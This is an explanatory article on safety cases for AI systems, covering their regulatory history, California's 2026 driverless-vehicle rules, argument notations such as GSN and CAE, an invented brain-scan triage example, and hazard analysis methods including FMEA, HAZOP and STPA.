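# Safety cases for AI systems before deployment: contents, scenario testing and regulatory demands

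## What is a safety case, and which AI systems call for one?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. The organisation that builds or runs the system prepares the case, and a regulator or customer examines it and can reject it. The practice developed in British industries where a single failure can kill many people, beginning with nuclear power. Engineers now also prepare safety cases for artificial intelligence (AI), and California's 2026 vehicle rules require them for driverless cars.

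### The definition and its parts

Most writers quote the definition of a safety case in the British Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007). It requires a contractor to supply a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for the system's safety in one application and one environment. The ministry's later guidance, *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), uses the same wording.

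Suppose a company wants to run driverless taxis in one city. Its safety argument is the reasoning that connects its evidence to the conclusion that the taxis are safe enough. Without that reasoning, a regulator has only test results and must guess what they prove. The evidence is whatever supports the argument, such as road trials, simulations, engineering analyses and inspection records. The Ministry of Defence asks contractors for several kinds of evidence, so that an error in one item does not undermine the whole argument. It also asks for more evidence when the potential risk is greater, the system is more complex or the circumstances are less familiar. A taxi company that relied on simulation alone would fall short of this standard, because one flaw in the simulator would affect every result.

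The stated use is carrying passengers, so the case does not cover the same software in a delivery lorry. The stated environment is the conditions in which the taxis will work, such as particular streets, speeds, weather and hours. Vehicle rules call these conditions the operational design domain, or operating domain for short. If a taxi is built for dry city streets, a good record there does not show that it is safe in snow.

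A compelling safety case would persuade a reader who has reason to doubt it. A comprehensible one makes sense to the people who must approve and run the system. A valid one has a conclusion that follows from evidence about the system as it exists, rather than its original design.

"Safe" also has a technical meaning, which allows for some risk. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as a taxi standing across a railway line. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be, so a taxi stalled on a main line poses a larger risk than one on a disused siding. A safeguard is a design feature, procedure or human role that prevents the hazard or limits the harm, such as a route planner rule that keeps taxis off level crossings. The Ministry of Defence counts a system as safe when the contractor has met the specific rules that apply and has shown that the remaining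 risk is tolerable or better and "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. This test leaves room for judgement, and much of the dispute over a real safety case is about whether one more safeguard was worth the cost.

Under the ministry's definition, a system may include staff, procedures, facilities and services along with equipment and software, so the taxi company's safety case has to cover its remote staff and depots as well as its driving software. A safety case can range from a few pages for low-risk equipment to a very large submission for nuclear licensing.

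### From detailed rules to proof by the operator

British nuclear regulation grew out of a 1957 fire at Windscale, in a reactor that made plutonium. Parliament responded with the first Nuclear Installations Act and a nuclear inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) dates the first formal use of safety cases to 1965. Under that year's Nuclear Installations Act, a plant needed a licence before it could operate, and a standard licence condition obliges the operator to produce and maintain an adequate safety case. After an explosion that killed 28 people at Flixborough in 1974 and a toxic release at Seveso, Italy, in 1976, chemical manufacturers also had to write safety reports on their sites. These changes did not affect the offshore oil industry, according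 to *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002), a history by an official who worked on offshore safety in Australia.

On 6 July 1988, gas escaped and exploded on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil and gas platform. Fires spread through the platform, and 167 men died. According to a speech in Parliament (Hansard, 1990), the public inquiry under Lord Cullen found that night staff had probably tried to restart a pump without knowing that a safety valve was missing.

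The energy secretary's statement on the inquiry, in Hansard (1990), shows that the Department of Energy had regularly inspected Piper Alpha, found deficiencies and successfully prosecuted its operator, Occidental. One of those prosecutions followed an earlier accident in which the company's permit-to-work system had broken down. Each shift uses that system to tell the next which equipment is out of service, and its failings also contributed to the disaster. Cullen concluded that senior managers were too easily satisfied that safety was being maintained, and that the state had paid too little attention to how Occidental managed safety.

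Cullen made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. The main one was that every operator should submit a safety case to the regulator, and that no new installation should start work until the regulator had accepted its case. The rule took effect in stages. *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, gives 30 November 1995 as the end of the transition, after which nobody could lawfully run an installation in British waters without an accepted case.

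Two older factory laws that Wilkinson compares show the change. Under regulations of 1965, nobody could use a power press after setting its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. This rule is prescriptive because the state works out the precaution and the employer carries it out. An act of 1961 instead set a goal: "Every dangerous part of machinery shall be securely fenced." The employer had to work out which parts were dangerous and how to fence them.

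A safety case extends the second approach by also requiring the operator to prove that it has met the goal. Barrell (1992), then head of the new offshore regulator, explained the difference in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*. Chemical manufacturers only had to give certain information in their safety reports, whereas an offshore operator had to demonstrate that its arrangements were adequate. The regulator's job is to test that demonstration and reject it if it is inadequate.

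This approach is some way from self-regulation because, as Wilkinson points out, once the regulator accepts a case it becomes an offence to run the installation in any other way. The operator has in effect written detailed rules for itself. Cullen also wanted to keep some prescriptive rules. Some had a good record. Many people credited the power press regulations with a dramatic fall in accidents, though Wilkinson doubted that anyone had studied the causes in detail and thought active inspection essential to the result. Power presses resemble one another and change slowly, so an official can feasibly write down the right precaution once. Habli and colleagues argue that where technology changes quickly, detailed rules tend to lag behind it, and the developer knows the system better than any official can. AI fits that description at least as well as oil platforms did. The weakness of safety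 cases is that they depend on a regulator competent enough to challenge them. Without that challenge they can become a paperwork exercise, as the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft found.

### Which AI systems call for one

Most AI systems, such as programs that recommend songs, do not need a safety case. Those that do fall into two overlapping classes.

A safety-critical system is one whose failure could kill people or seriously damage property or the environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) applies this usual engineering definition to AI. Examples include driverless taxis and software that recommends drug treatment for sepsis in intensive care. Habli and colleagues describe how a poor recommendation from such software could result in a patient with high blood pressure receiving a drug that raises it further.

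A rights-impacting system is one whose output helps decide matters such as benefits, liberty, employment, housing or equal treatment. Examples include software that flags welfare claims as suspected fraud and tools that rank job applicants. Neither poses a direct physical danger, but a family may lose its income because of the first, and the second may shut a whole group of people out of work. Some systems belong to both classes, such as a program that decides which patients see a doctor first, which can injure patients and treat them unequally.

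The US government turned this distinction into administrative policy in March 2024, when the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), a memo numbered M-24-10. OMB directed federal agencies to manage the risks of their own AI and defined "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI as separate categories. Agencies had to follow minimum practices for both, and OMB listed uses it presumed to fall into each, according to AHIMA's *Office of Management and Budget Memorandum Advancing Governance Innovation and Risk Management*.

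M-24-10 no longer applies. On 3 April 2025, under a new president, OMB issued memorandum M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which "rescinds and replaces" it. The new memorandum merges the two categories into one, "high-impact AI". The law firm Wiley, in *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, sets out the definition. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following:

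- privacy, or a person's civil rights and liberties
- the chance to get schooling, a home, insurance, a loan or a job, or to join other programmes
- the use of essential government services
- people's health and physical safety
- the safety of the public, or of critical infrastructure
- strategic assets, such as valuable property and classified information

The merger dropped fewer requirements than the change of president might suggest. ML Strategies notes that agencies must still test high-impact systems before deployment and assess their impact. They must also stop using systems that fail, according to Biometric Update's *Trump administration announces overhaul of federal AI policy*. In a March 2026 law review article comparing the two documents, Friedler (2026) treats both as civil rights protections.

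Much depends on the words "principal basis", because an agency could argue that a caseworker makes the decision and the software only advises, even if the caseworker nearly always follows the advice. Both memoranda also govern only federal agencies' use of AI, so they do not cover private landlords or employers. Testing and an impact assessment supply evidence for a safety case but do not amount to one, since an agency can complete both without arguing that the results show the system is fit to use. The older pair of categories remains more useful for analysis, because very different tests are needed to detect late braking in a car and a wrongly refused benefit.

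General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, are harder to classify. Feakins and colleagues count the most advanced ones as safety-critical in some deployments, so whether a model calls for a safety case depends on where it is used. Researchers have nonetheless begun to draft safety cases for the models alone, mainly to show that a model lacks some dangerous ability or that its developer can control it. Habli and colleagues regard that work as essential but incomplete. They treat an argument about the model as one part of a larger case for the whole system, which also covers the people, equipment and setting around it. This follows from the definition, because a safety case is partly about a system's stated use and environment, and a model considered alone may have neither.

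### Why learned software strains the older practice

Traditional safety engineering starts from a specification. An engineer specifies that a valve must close above a certain pressure, a programmer writes the code to close it, and a tester checks the code against the specification. Learned software has no such specification for its most important behaviour. To build a pedestrian detector, developers give a program many labelled images, and the training process adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Nobody has written a full definition of a pedestrian to check the program against, and tests cover only a sample of what it will encounter on the street. Much of the safety argument therefore has to be about the data, such as whether the images include wheelchair users or people in dark clothes in the rain.

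Change also causes problems. A repair to conventional software usually affects a part that engineers can identify and retest. Retraining a model on new data may change its answers in situations the developers didn't mean to affect, in which case earlier test results no longer describe the system. The environment can also change while the software stays the same, as when a new kind of scooter appears on the streets. In 2007, the Ministry of Defence already required contractors to assess how every change, planned or unplanned, affected safety, and to keep the safety documents consistent with the current system. Meeting that requirement takes much more work when updates arrive every few weeks.

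There is also less human help to fall back on. Habli and colleagues observe that, until recently, partial automation of tasks like driving and diagnosis relied on human oversight as a central safeguard, and that established standards assumed a high degree of control over the system and its surroundings. A driverless taxi on an open street has neither that oversight nor that degree of control. Even a person who remains in charge may be unable to see why the software gave its answer, or may work in a place where staff do not feel safe to disagree with it.

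The safety case format can still suit AI, because a regulator that sets goals does not need to know in advance which test suits a neural network. The difficulty is the evidence, since the developer has to prove claims with methods that are still new.

### Why the case comes before deployment

A hazard is cheapest to remove while the system is still being designed. Wilkinson describes an oil company that, while preparing a safety case for a platform from the 1970s, discovered long stretches of pressure-relief pipework with no emergency shutdown valves. The company found the problem by reviewing its platform systematically, without prompting from the regulator, and the modifications cost about £6 million. A designer who did the same review before construction could have fixed the problem by changing the plans.

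Regulators therefore set early deadlines for safety cases. Offshore operators had to submit theirs far enough ahead for discussion "before irrevocable decisions are taken", in Barrell's words. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) explains in *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026) that a developer needs a safety report to justify starting safety-related construction, which typically means the first structural concrete. AI developers make equivalent decisions when they choose the task, training data and sensors, which are hard to change once a product depends on them.

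The other reason is to protect the people at risk. ONR's *Safety cases* tells inspectors that, before a hazard poses any risk, the operator should explain how it will control it. Once driverless taxis are on the road, pedestrians who never agreed to take part in a trial are harmed by whatever the company failed to find. Likewise, a claimant can lose their benefit while an agency discovers that its fraud software is wrong.

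A round of tests just before release is not necessarily enough to show that a system is safe. Feakins and colleagues criticise much of the work on advanced AI models for arguing that a system is safe to release because testers found nothing wrong with it. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and that a bird-strike test is only one of many steps. Early in a project, the safety case consists mostly of intentions and claims, and developers add evidence as the design matures. Some evidence, such as how the system copes with rare events in traffic, will become available only in service, so developers have to keep updating the case after launch.

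Starting a safety case early also makes it easier to abandon an unsafe design. The Ministry of Defence accepts "not safe enough" as a valid conclusion, and wants project teams to reach it before they have spent much time and money on a design that will never perform adequately. A company that begins its case a month before launch, with the vehicles built and the launch date public, has a strong incentive to conclude that they are safe enough.

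## What does a safety case contain, and how does its argument work?

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026 that set out what a manufacturer's safety case should contain. The legal text, the DMV's *Order to Adopt*, closely follows the British Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case. The manufacturer has to show that its driving system poses no unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury.

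The safety case must describe evidence in five areas: functional safety, safety of the intended function, AI safety, cybersecurity and operational safety. Functional safety concerns faults, such as a failed brake sensor. Safety of the intended function concerns equipment that works as designed but is still not good enough, such as an undamaged camera pointing into a low sun.

### California's 14 elements and the UL 4600 standard

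The description must also cover 14 "core safety information elements". The table groups them by subject and gives rough equivalents for hospital software and for software that checks benefit claims.

| Group | California's elements | Equivalent in hospital or benefits software |
|---|---|---|
| System and use | Use case; system design; vehicle integration | Whose scans or claims the software handles, who acts on its output, and how it connects to existing records |
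| Operating domain | Operational design domain* | Scanner models and patient ages, or types of benefit |
| Testing | Validation and verification testing | Tests on local scans or past claims |
| People and remote operations | Human-machine interactions; safety management system; fleet maintenance and operations; remote operations* | How staff see and question an output, who answers for safety, and how the supplier maintains the software |
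| Incident response | Incident response and analysis; post-crash response and data; first responder interactions* | How staff find and help the people harmed, for example by recalling a patient or restoring a payment |
| Security and misuse | Cybersecurity; misuse mitigation* | How to protect records, and how to stop staff treating a flag as a diagnosis or as proof of fraud |

*Driverless testing and deployment only.

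A manufacturer that leaves out an element must justify the omission. The rules demand much more detail on some elements than on others. For remote operations, the manufacturer must state what triggers a call for help, how quickly staff respond, what they can see and how they are trained. It must also give the average and maximum communication delays and describe how it tested whether the service copes with them. For testing, it must describe its processes, but explaining how the tests cover dangerous situations, including ones nobody has yet identified, is optional. A manufacturer could therefore meet the rules as written while saying little about its most important tests.

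The manufacturer also doesn't have to hand over all its evidence. An earlier draft of the rules would have required a "completed" safety case. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that manufacturers refine a safety case throughout a system's life, and that the full evidence may be very technical and bulky. The department instead chose to require a description of how the evidence supports the case. An official can use that description to check the reasoning, but would have to ask for more to check the results.

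Vehicle engineers already had a longer checklist in UL 4600, which the US standards body Underwriters Laboratories (UL) first published in 2020. Each clause comes with prompts, graded from mandatory to recommended, about problems the developer may have overlooked. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* mentions lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tyre treads lying on a freshly paved black road. A developer can exclude a difficult condition from the operating domain, but must argue that the exclusion does not create an unacceptable risk. In an example from the standard's third edition (UL, 2023), a company that excludes snow must still deal with snow that nobody forecast, perhaps by showing that its vehicles can stop safely in their lane and that snow is rare enough where they operate for those stops to be tolerable.

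UL 4600 covers engineering in more depth than California's list, including design tools, data integrity and inaccurate simulations, but California requires more about people. UL 4600 leaves out whether a vehicle is safe while a remote human drives it, and most cybersecurity detail. According to a summary by the law firm Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), industry commenters objected that California's requirement went further than the UL 4600 definition of a safety case, and the DMV rejected the objection. A company with a complete UL 4600 safety case would probably need to add to it to satisfy California.

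UL's *Intent and key principles* explains that UL 4600 contains no pass/fail criteria and no acceptable level of risk. Covington notes that California does not define "unreasonable risk".

Most of California's elements also apply to medicine and administration, because any system has users, limits, tests and incidents. The elements on crashes and first responders have only loose equivalents there. The list also lacks a way for claimants to learn the reasons for a decision and challenge it, which a benefits office would need.

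### How the argument connects claims to evidence

A company could write something under all 14 headings without proving that its vehicles are safe. The proof has to come from the argument, which Fratrik and Nneji (2020), in *We Deliver the Promise of Autonomy*, reduce to three questions: what "safe" means, why the developer thinks the system is safe, and where the data are.

The top claim, such as "these taxis are acceptably safe to carry passengers in this city", answers the question about meaning. No single test could settle a claim that broad, so the author keeps dividing it into sub-claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support or refute. One sub-claim might be that the taxi avoids pedestrians, which divides again into detecting them early enough and then braking or steering in time. Each claim has a context, such as the streets and speeds it covers. It may also rest on assumptions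 that the author doesn't prove in that part of the case. For example, the claim about braking may rest on the assumption that depots replace worn brake pads on schedule.

Each division of a claim into smaller claims needs a reason. If the author argues that the taxis are safe because the company has controlled five hazards, the conclusion follows only if no other hazard matters. The case therefore needs a further claim that the list of hazards is complete enough, supported by a hazard analysis.

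A safety case also needs to explain why its evidence supports its claim, and this explanation is easy to leave out. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) works through a government pilot in which an AI model replaced one of the two people who score suppliers' bids. Nobody knows the correct score for a bid, so the researchers measured how consistent the reviewers were with each other. On 200 synthetic bids, the inconsistency rate was 2.8% for a human paired with the AI and 3.0% for two humans. The limit set in advance was 5%. Lee and colleagues concluded that the new process was at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one.

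Those figures support a narrower claim. The difference is equivalent to less than half a bid in 200, and two reviewers can agree on a wrong or unfair score. A system noticeably less consistent than two people would also have passed under the 5% limit. The team also measured fairness and the quality of the reviewers' justifications, but a claim about fairness needs its own argument from those results, because agreement between reviewers cannot establish fairness.

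### Two notations and a method for learned components

In a long document, a reader can easily lose track of which evidence supports which claim, so many engineers draw the argument as a diagram. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) arranges it as a tree. Goals contain the claims, strategies explain how the author divided a goal into smaller ones, and solutions point to the evidence. Context, assumptions and justifications have their own symbols. A hollow diamond under a goal means the author has not yet supported it, so a reviewer can find unfinished branches quickly.

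Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) has fewer symbols than GSN. Lee and colleagues define a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object, and an argument as the rule that connects a claim to the sub-claims or evidence beneath it. The argument has its own box in the diagram, so a missing reason is easy to spot. In GSN, an author can draw an arrow straight from a goal to a test report without explaining why the report is enough. GSN is better at showing context and assumptions, which a CAE author often has to put into the wording of the claims. Neither notation shows whether a reason is good, and a tidy diagram can make a weak argument look stronger.

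For machine-learned components, researchers at the University of York developed a method called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). The developer works through six stages and builds part of the argument at each:

1. Scoping: work out what the model does in the wider system and which hazards it could contribute to.
2. Requirements: turn the system's safety requirements into ones that engineers can test the model against.
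3. Data management: justify the training and test data as relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. Model learning: show that the way the model was trained suits those requirements.
5. Verification: test the model on data kept apart from its training.
6. Deployment: show that the model still meets its requirements inside the working system.

Habli and colleagues illustrate the learning stage with the sepsis software mentioned earlier, which recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. A sudden large change in dose can injure a patient. The original model recommended such a change in 35% of the cases examined, while clinicians had made one in 3% of the same cases. The developers gave the model information about the relative change in dose and penalized large changes during training. After retraining, the model's rate fell to 8%.

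AMLAS helped here because it led the developers from a clinical hazard to a specific change in training. The new figure of 8% is still more than double the clinicians' rate, so the safety case would have to explain why it is acceptable. The top claim in AMLAS is only that the model satisfies its given safety requirements in a defined environment, so a model can meet them all and still hurt someone if the requirements omit a hazard.

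### An invented example: finding brain bleeds

In this invented example, a hospital wants software that examines emergency head scans as they arrive and moves those with suspected brain bleeds to the front of the radiologist's queue. In testing, the software detected 380 of 400 bleeds, or 95%. Allowing for chance variation in the sample, the true rate is probably between about 92% and 97%. The hospital's acceptance criterion, set before testing, was that this whole range must be above 90%, so the software passed.

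The main parts of the argument are:

- Top claim: using the software to order the queue is acceptably safe for adults who have emergency head scans at this hospital.
- Context: the hospital has two named scanner models, and a radiologist reads every scan, whether or not the software flags it.
- Assumption: the radiologists' final reports correctly identified the bleeds used in the test.
- Sub-claim 1: the software moves nearly all bleeds forward. The evidence is the test on 400 bleeds.
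- Sub-claim 2: false alarms do not crowd the front of the queue. The evidence is a month in which the software ran silently and staff counted its flags.
- Sub-claim 3: radiologists read unflagged scans as carefully as before. The evidence is a trial comparing their error rates with and without the software.
- Sub-claim 4: if the software stops, the queue returns to order of arrival. The evidence is a planned shutdown.

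The test supports sub-claim 1 because the hospital used scans of every bleed confirmed in its emergency department over 18 months, and the developer had trained on none of them. If the developer had picked 400 clear examples, or had trained on some of the scans, the software might have scored 95% and done much worse on new patients. The interval of 92 to 97% would not reflect this, because it accounts only for chance variation and assumes that the sample resembles future patients.

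### Defeaters and how to answer them

An author who wants approval will look for support and may stop once there seems to be enough. In Assurance 2.0, a method that builds on CAE, the author also searches for objections, or defeaters. The author records each one in the case and answers it with new evidence, a design change or a narrower claim. The author states any remaining doubt and explains why it is tolerable. The aim is to examine objections so thoroughly that new information is unlikely to change the conclusion.

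The most serious defeater for the brain-scan software is that the 20 patients it missed now wait longer, because flagged patients overtake them. Suppose a typical patient used to wait 60 minutes, behind six scans that each took ten minutes to read. The software flags one scan an hour, including false alarms, and each flagged scan goes ahead of an unflagged one already waiting. A missed patient now waits about 72 minutes, because just over one flagged scan jumps ahead in that time. A flagged patient waits about ten minutes. The average for all 400 patients falls from 60 minutes to about 13, so a report that gave only the average would not show that 20 patients are worse off.

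This defeater applies to the step from "the software finds 95% of bleeds" to "ordering the queue this way is safe", not to the test result. The hospital can partly answer it by programming the queue to move any scan to the front after 90 minutes, and by letting doctors mark a patient as urgent whatever the software finds. It can then replay a year of past arrivals to check that the limit works on the busiest nights. The safety case should state the remaining risk, which is that about one in 20 patients with a bleed will typically wait 12 minutes longer than before, and occasionally more. Senior doctors have to decide whether the 50 minutes saved for the other 19 justifies this delay.

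Their decision also depends on who the missed patients are. Habli and colleagues argue that a developer should rule out arrangements in which one group bears a system's risks but gets none of its benefits. Suppose 40 of the 400 bleeds were thin ones along the edge of the brain, and the software found only 28 of them. Its detection rate would be 70% for thin bleeds and 98% for the rest. The hospital could no longer say that everyone with a bleed had the same chance of being seen sooner. Judged on thin bleeds alone, the software would fail the 90% criterion, and the hospital would have to retrain it or justify the difference.

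Another defeater appears when the hospital buys a new scanner model. The 400 test scans came from the old machines, and the new images may differ in contrast or sharpness, so good test results are a poor guide to how the system will perform on them. Habli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gradually added haze, blur and contrast changes to pictures and tested several image classifiers. The classifiers got worse at different rates, and which one performed best changed as haze increased.

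The hospital can answer this defeater by having the software ignore scans from the new machine, which stay in order of arrival until a separate test on that machine's images meets the same criterion. As with snow in UL 4600, the exclusion adds a claim to prove, that the software reliably recognises which machine produced a scan. Patients scanned on the new machine also face the overtaking problem, because flagged patients from the old machines go ahead of them. The hospital may decide to switch the software off for all scans until the test is finished. The safety case should also record a smaller remaining doubt, that the manufacturer of an old scanner might update its image processing without telling anyone.

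### How reviewers judge confidence

After the author answers the known defeaters, a reviewer still has to decide how far to believe the argument. Habli and colleagues keep this question separate from the safety argument. They mark important links in a GSN diagram with black squares, called assurance claim points, each leading to an argument about confidence. For a link to the list of hazardous scenarios, that argument covers how engineers generated, reviewed and updated the list. In the brain-scan case, one square might lead to an account of how radiologists confirmed the 400 bleeds.

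Under Assurance 2.0, reviewers check whether the conclusion would follow if all the evidence were correct. They also consider how well each piece of evidence distinguishes the claim from its opposite. If the software found only 85% of bleeds, it would almost never detect 380 out of 400, so the test is strong evidence that the rate is higher. A survey in which radiologists said they liked the software would be weak evidence, because they might say the same at either rate. Finally, reviewers weigh the remaining doubts.

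Some engineers want to go further and calculate one figure for the whole argument. A reviewer might be 95% confident that each of the four sub-claims about the brain-scan software is true. This confidence is unrelated to the software's 95% detection rate. If the top claim needs all four to be true, multiplying the confidence figures gives about 81%. Supporters say the calculation exposes weak points and stops reviewers from overlooking how small doubts add up.

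Critics reply that the result depends on how finely the author divides the argument. If the author splits each sub-claim into five and the reviewer again gives each part 95%, the product falls to 36%, although the software hasn't changed. A supporter could answer that narrower claims deserve more confidence, and at 99% each the product is back to 82%. The arithmetic is correct, but reviewers would have to reliably distinguish 95% from 99% confidence in claims for which they often have no statistics.

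Multiplication also assumes that the claims are independent. Without that assumption, four claims at 95% each give a combined figure anywhere from 80 to 95%, which is not too troubling. The error can be far more serious when several pieces of evidence support the same claim. If two tests each have a 10% chance of being misleading, multiplying gives a 1% chance that both are. But if both would be misled by the same errors in the radiology reports, the true chance could be close to 10%.

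Probabilities are useful for parts of a case with good data, such as the detection rate. A single figure for the whole argument is much harder to defend, because it combines measurements with opinions and leaves out hazards that nobody has considered. Until someone noticed that flagged patients would overtake the missed ones, for example, the calculation would have left out that risk.

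## How are failure modes found and safeguards justified?

A safety case can only address hazards that somebody has noticed, and more tests of the brain-scan software's detection rate would not have revealed the overtaking problem. Engineers therefore search systematically for failure modes, the ways a system or one of its parts can go wrong. They then have to show that the safeguards against them would work.

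### Where the danger comes from

The vehicle standard ISO 26262 addresses functional safety, which includes both programming mistakes and broken parts. ISO 21448, published in 2022, addresses the safety of the intended function, where parts work correctly but are inadequate for the situation. It also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep while an assistance system steers.

Deliberate attacks are mainly a cybersecurity concern, but some can be carried out without a computer. In 2023, activists immobilised driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

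Each source of danger needs a different remedy. For example, a spare camera helps when the first one breaks, but not against glare from a low sun, which affects both.

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into a grid, shown here with invented examples.

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | A pedestrian crosses a dry street in daylight, and tests show that the taxi stops | A situation nobody has tested, which the taxi would handle well |
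| Unsafe | Low sun hides a pedestrian from the camera | Two people carry a large mirror across the road, nobody has thought of this, and the taxi would not stop |

Developers deal with known unsafe scenarios by changing the design or excluding the conditions from the operating domain. They look for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and road trials. A good search lengthens the list of known dangers at first, so a short list may mean either a safe system or a poor search. Because nobody can prove that no unknown dangers remain, a developer can only argue that surprises have become rare enough. That argument weakens when the streets or the software change.

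### Four ways to search

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with a list of parts or of steps in a process. In radiotherapy, errors come more often from workflow than from equipment or software, according to *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*, so hospitals usually list steps. A team asks how each step could fail and what would follow. It then scores each failure, often from 1 to 10, for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three scores to produce a ranked list of failures to fix. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) covers 62 studies, 48 of which used a standard form of FMEA.

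A team's list of failure modes can have large gaps. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared two hospital teams' analyses of two antibiotics with incidents that staff had reported. Nine of the 22 incidents were of kinds the teams had not listed, and seven of those nine were missed doses.

The ranking is also unreliable, because the scores show only which failure is worse on each factor, not by how much. For example, one failure might score 3 for severity and 8 for likelihood, another 8 and 3, and both 8 for detection. Multiplying the scores gives 192 for each failure. Adding one point to both severity scores gives 256 and 216, which ranks the less severe failure higher. Some teams avoid this by treating every very severe failure as high-risk, whatever its combined score.

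FMEA normally considers one failure at a time, so it can miss dangerous combinations. It also takes time that staff may not have. In a six-month hospital trial described in *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, staff proposed 19 analyses and completed eight. They dropped seven because participants were too busy.

A fault tree starts with one unwanted event, such as "the taxi fails to brake", and works backwards to its causes. The analyst connects causes with an AND gate if all of them must occur and an OR gate if any one is enough. The finished tree shows the smallest combinations of faults that would produce the event and, if failure rates are known, how likely the event is.

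Suppose the main brakes fail in one emergency stop in 10,000 and the backup brakes in one in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both sets fail in one stop in 10 million. But if both depend on a power supply that fails in one stop in 100,000, total brake failure is about 100 times more likely. This is a common-cause failure, and an analyst who leaves the power supply out of the fault tree badly underestimates the risk.

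Fault trees also miss any unwanted event that nobody chose to analyse. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, add that the probability calculations assume random failures, but software and people do not fail randomly. An unwelcome result can also discourage an organisation from calculating probabilities. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success, and NASA then relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

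A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts with a description of what each part of the design should do. A team combines guide words such as "no", "more", "late" and "other than" with each property of the design. For a message giving a pedestrian's position, the team would ask what happens if no message arrives, if it arrives late or if it describes something other than a pedestrian. The team records the deviations, causes, consequences and actions in a worksheet. The method began in the process industries, but IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), the international standard, includes examples from train protection and emergency planning.

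*Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) points out that HAZOP depends heavily on the team's skill and that the number of combinations can become unmanageable. Thirty messages with four properties and eight guide words would give 960 deviations to discuss. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) notes that the method also assumes problems begin with a departure from the intended design, so it can miss cases where the intention itself is unsuitable. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington State that fitted anti-theft devices to disable any car that moved with its engine off. The devices worked as intended on the state's car ferries, but nobody could then drive the rental cars off, and the ferries came to a standstill.

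### Looking for unsafe commands

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) can find dangers like this because it doesn't require anything to break or depart from its design. The analyst starts with the losses to prevent and the hazards that could cause them, then diagrams who or what gives each command and what feedback they receive. For each command, the analyst asks whether it would be dangerous to omit it, give it, time it badly, stop it too soon, or continue it too long. The analyst then works out why each dangerous case might occur and writes requirements to prevent it.

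Leveson and Thomas use the Mars Polar Lander as an example. Its software had to shut down the descent engines when sensors in the legs detected landing. Unfolding the legs produced false signals, as engineers could have expected, but nobody had put this in the software requirements. The software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

In the brain-scan queue, the main command is "move this scan to the front".

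| How the command can be unsafe | Example | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The software does not move a scan with a bleed | A limit on how long any scan can wait |
| Given when harmful | A false alarm goes ahead of a patient whom a doctor has marked urgent | Doctors' marks outrank the software's flags |
| Badly timed | A slow network delays the images, so the flag arrives late | An alert when analysis takes more than five minutes |
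| Continued too long | A flag stays on after the radiologist has read the scan | The signed report clears the flag |

Ambiguous feedback can also mislead users. If the software ignores scans from a new machine, a missing flag can mean either "no bleed found" or "not analysed". When a scan has not been analysed, a radiologist who assumes that no bleed was found will be falsely reassured, even though the software and the screen are working correctly. Displaying "not analysed" would remove the ambiguity.

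Leveson and Thomas report that STPA has found everything older methods found and more, at much lower cost. They advocate the method, and independent support is mixed. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), participants were 12% more effective with STPA than with FMEA and 21% more effective than with fault trees. But STPA took 22 minutes longer than FMEA and 28 minutes longer than fault trees.

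STPA also doesn't show which problems are most likely. In one radiosurgery study in the review by Hindmarsh and colleagues, FMEA identified 132 failure modes and marked eight as high-risk. STPA identified 83 unsafe commands and 472 ways they might arise, but did not rank them.

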